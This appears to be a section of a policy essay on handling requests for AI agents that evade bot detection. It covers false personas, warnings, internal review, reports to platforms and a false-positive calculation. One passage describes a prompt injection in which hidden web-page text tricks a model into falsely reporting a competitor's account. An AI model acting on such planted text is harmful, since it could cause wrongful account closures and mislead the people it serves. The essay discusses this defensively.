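The owner of a software firm who wants an agent to answer questions about email has a legitimate aim. The model could draft answers for the owner to check and post, or help set up an account labelled as automated where the forum allows one. It should not add random delays to make the account seem human. If the owner asks for irregular timing without giving a reason, the model can suggest a labelled account, which makes the timing much less important.

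However, if the agent is to pose as a customer, the model should refuse to write an invented testimonial, because a label would not make the testimonial true. The operator could still ask for an honest advertisement.

#### Running false personas

A request for dozens of invented customers or voters contains little that a model could legitimately help with, because its whole purpose is deception. If the developer only refuses, the operator may simply reword the request, so the developer should also review the account and suspend it if the evidence is strong. Suspension should require more evidence than a refusal because it can interrupt all of a customer's work with the model, including unrelated work.

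There are a few legitimate exceptions. Anthropic permits clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, and researchers may need false accounts on a closed platform such as DartPost, where participants know that there are bots. An experiment on an ordinary forum would need permission from the people who run it, however important the research, as the dispute over the University of Zurich experiment showed.

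### Warnings, internal reviews and notices to platforms

Developers can flag a request by warning the user, sending it to their own staff for review or telling the platform. These actions have very different consequences, and a policy that requires developers to "report evasion" would not distinguish between them.

A warning stays between the model and the user. For example, the model could tell the software firm's owner that Reddit requires automated accounts to register. This would often be enough for someone who did not know the rules, and a mistaken warning does little harm. However, a dishonest operator would learn which part of the request attracted attention.

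Internal review is already normal practice. Anthropic monitors use of its products and can warn customers, limit their access or end it. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says Google combines automated systems with human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes automated detection, and OpenAI lets customers appeal its decisions. These systems look for misuse in general, and the companies' policies do not state how often the systems wrongly flag customers for evading bot detection.

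Reviewers may have to read private material to understand a request. An agent's session can include emails, customer records or questions about an illness, some of it from people who have never used the developer's product. Developers can limit this intrusion by initially showing reviewers only the relevant part of a session and recording who opens the rest.

A mistaken report to the platform can do much more damage than a mistaken refusal. It could link a customer's real name to an anonymous forum account, or cause the platform to close an account that broke no rules. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies mention reports to outside bodies only in connection with child sexual abuse. Under its Model Spec, OpenAI may also refer cases to the police after human review if they involve an "imminent threat of serious physical harm" or other severe risks to public safety. A planted comment about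 newsletter software falls far short of that standard.

To see how errors could accumulate, suppose a developer screens 1 million agent sessions, of which 1,000 involve deceptive evasion. Its software flags 80% of those 1,000 and 0.5% of the rest. Staff then confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 5% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Deceptive sessions | Innocent sessions | Innocent share |
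|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| Flagged by software | 800 | 4,995 | 86% |
| Confirmed by staff | 720 | About 250 | 26% |

In this hypothetical case, staff would read nearly 5,000 innocent sessions. If the developer notified platforms about every session its staff confirmed, about a quarter of the notices would be wrong. A platform might treat a notice as proof and close the account without investigating.

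Developers should notify a platform only when they have evidence from more than one session. Good evidence would include several accounts under one operator's control, stored biographies for invented people, and instructions to deny being a bot. A person should review the evidence, and the notice should normally contain account names and dates, which the platform could check against its own records, instead of whole conversations. The developer should also tell the customer and offer an appeal, unless a warning would endanger someone or ruin an investigation. A network of false personas could meet this standard, but a shopping agent or a single request for random delays would not.

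The model itself should not contact the platform. OpenAI forbids its models to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. The rule is sensible here because a model often lacks the information to tell an authorised test from an attack. Someone could also trick it into making a false report, for instance with hidden text on a web page that makes a competitor's account look like part of a bot network.

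Reporting an add-on to its marketplace is much easier to justify than reporting a customer. The listing is public, so the developer can cite the seller's promises without revealing anyone's conversations. If the seller promises undetectable accounts on Reddit, the marketplace can remove the add-on for everyone without deciding which of the people who downloaded it meant to deceive.
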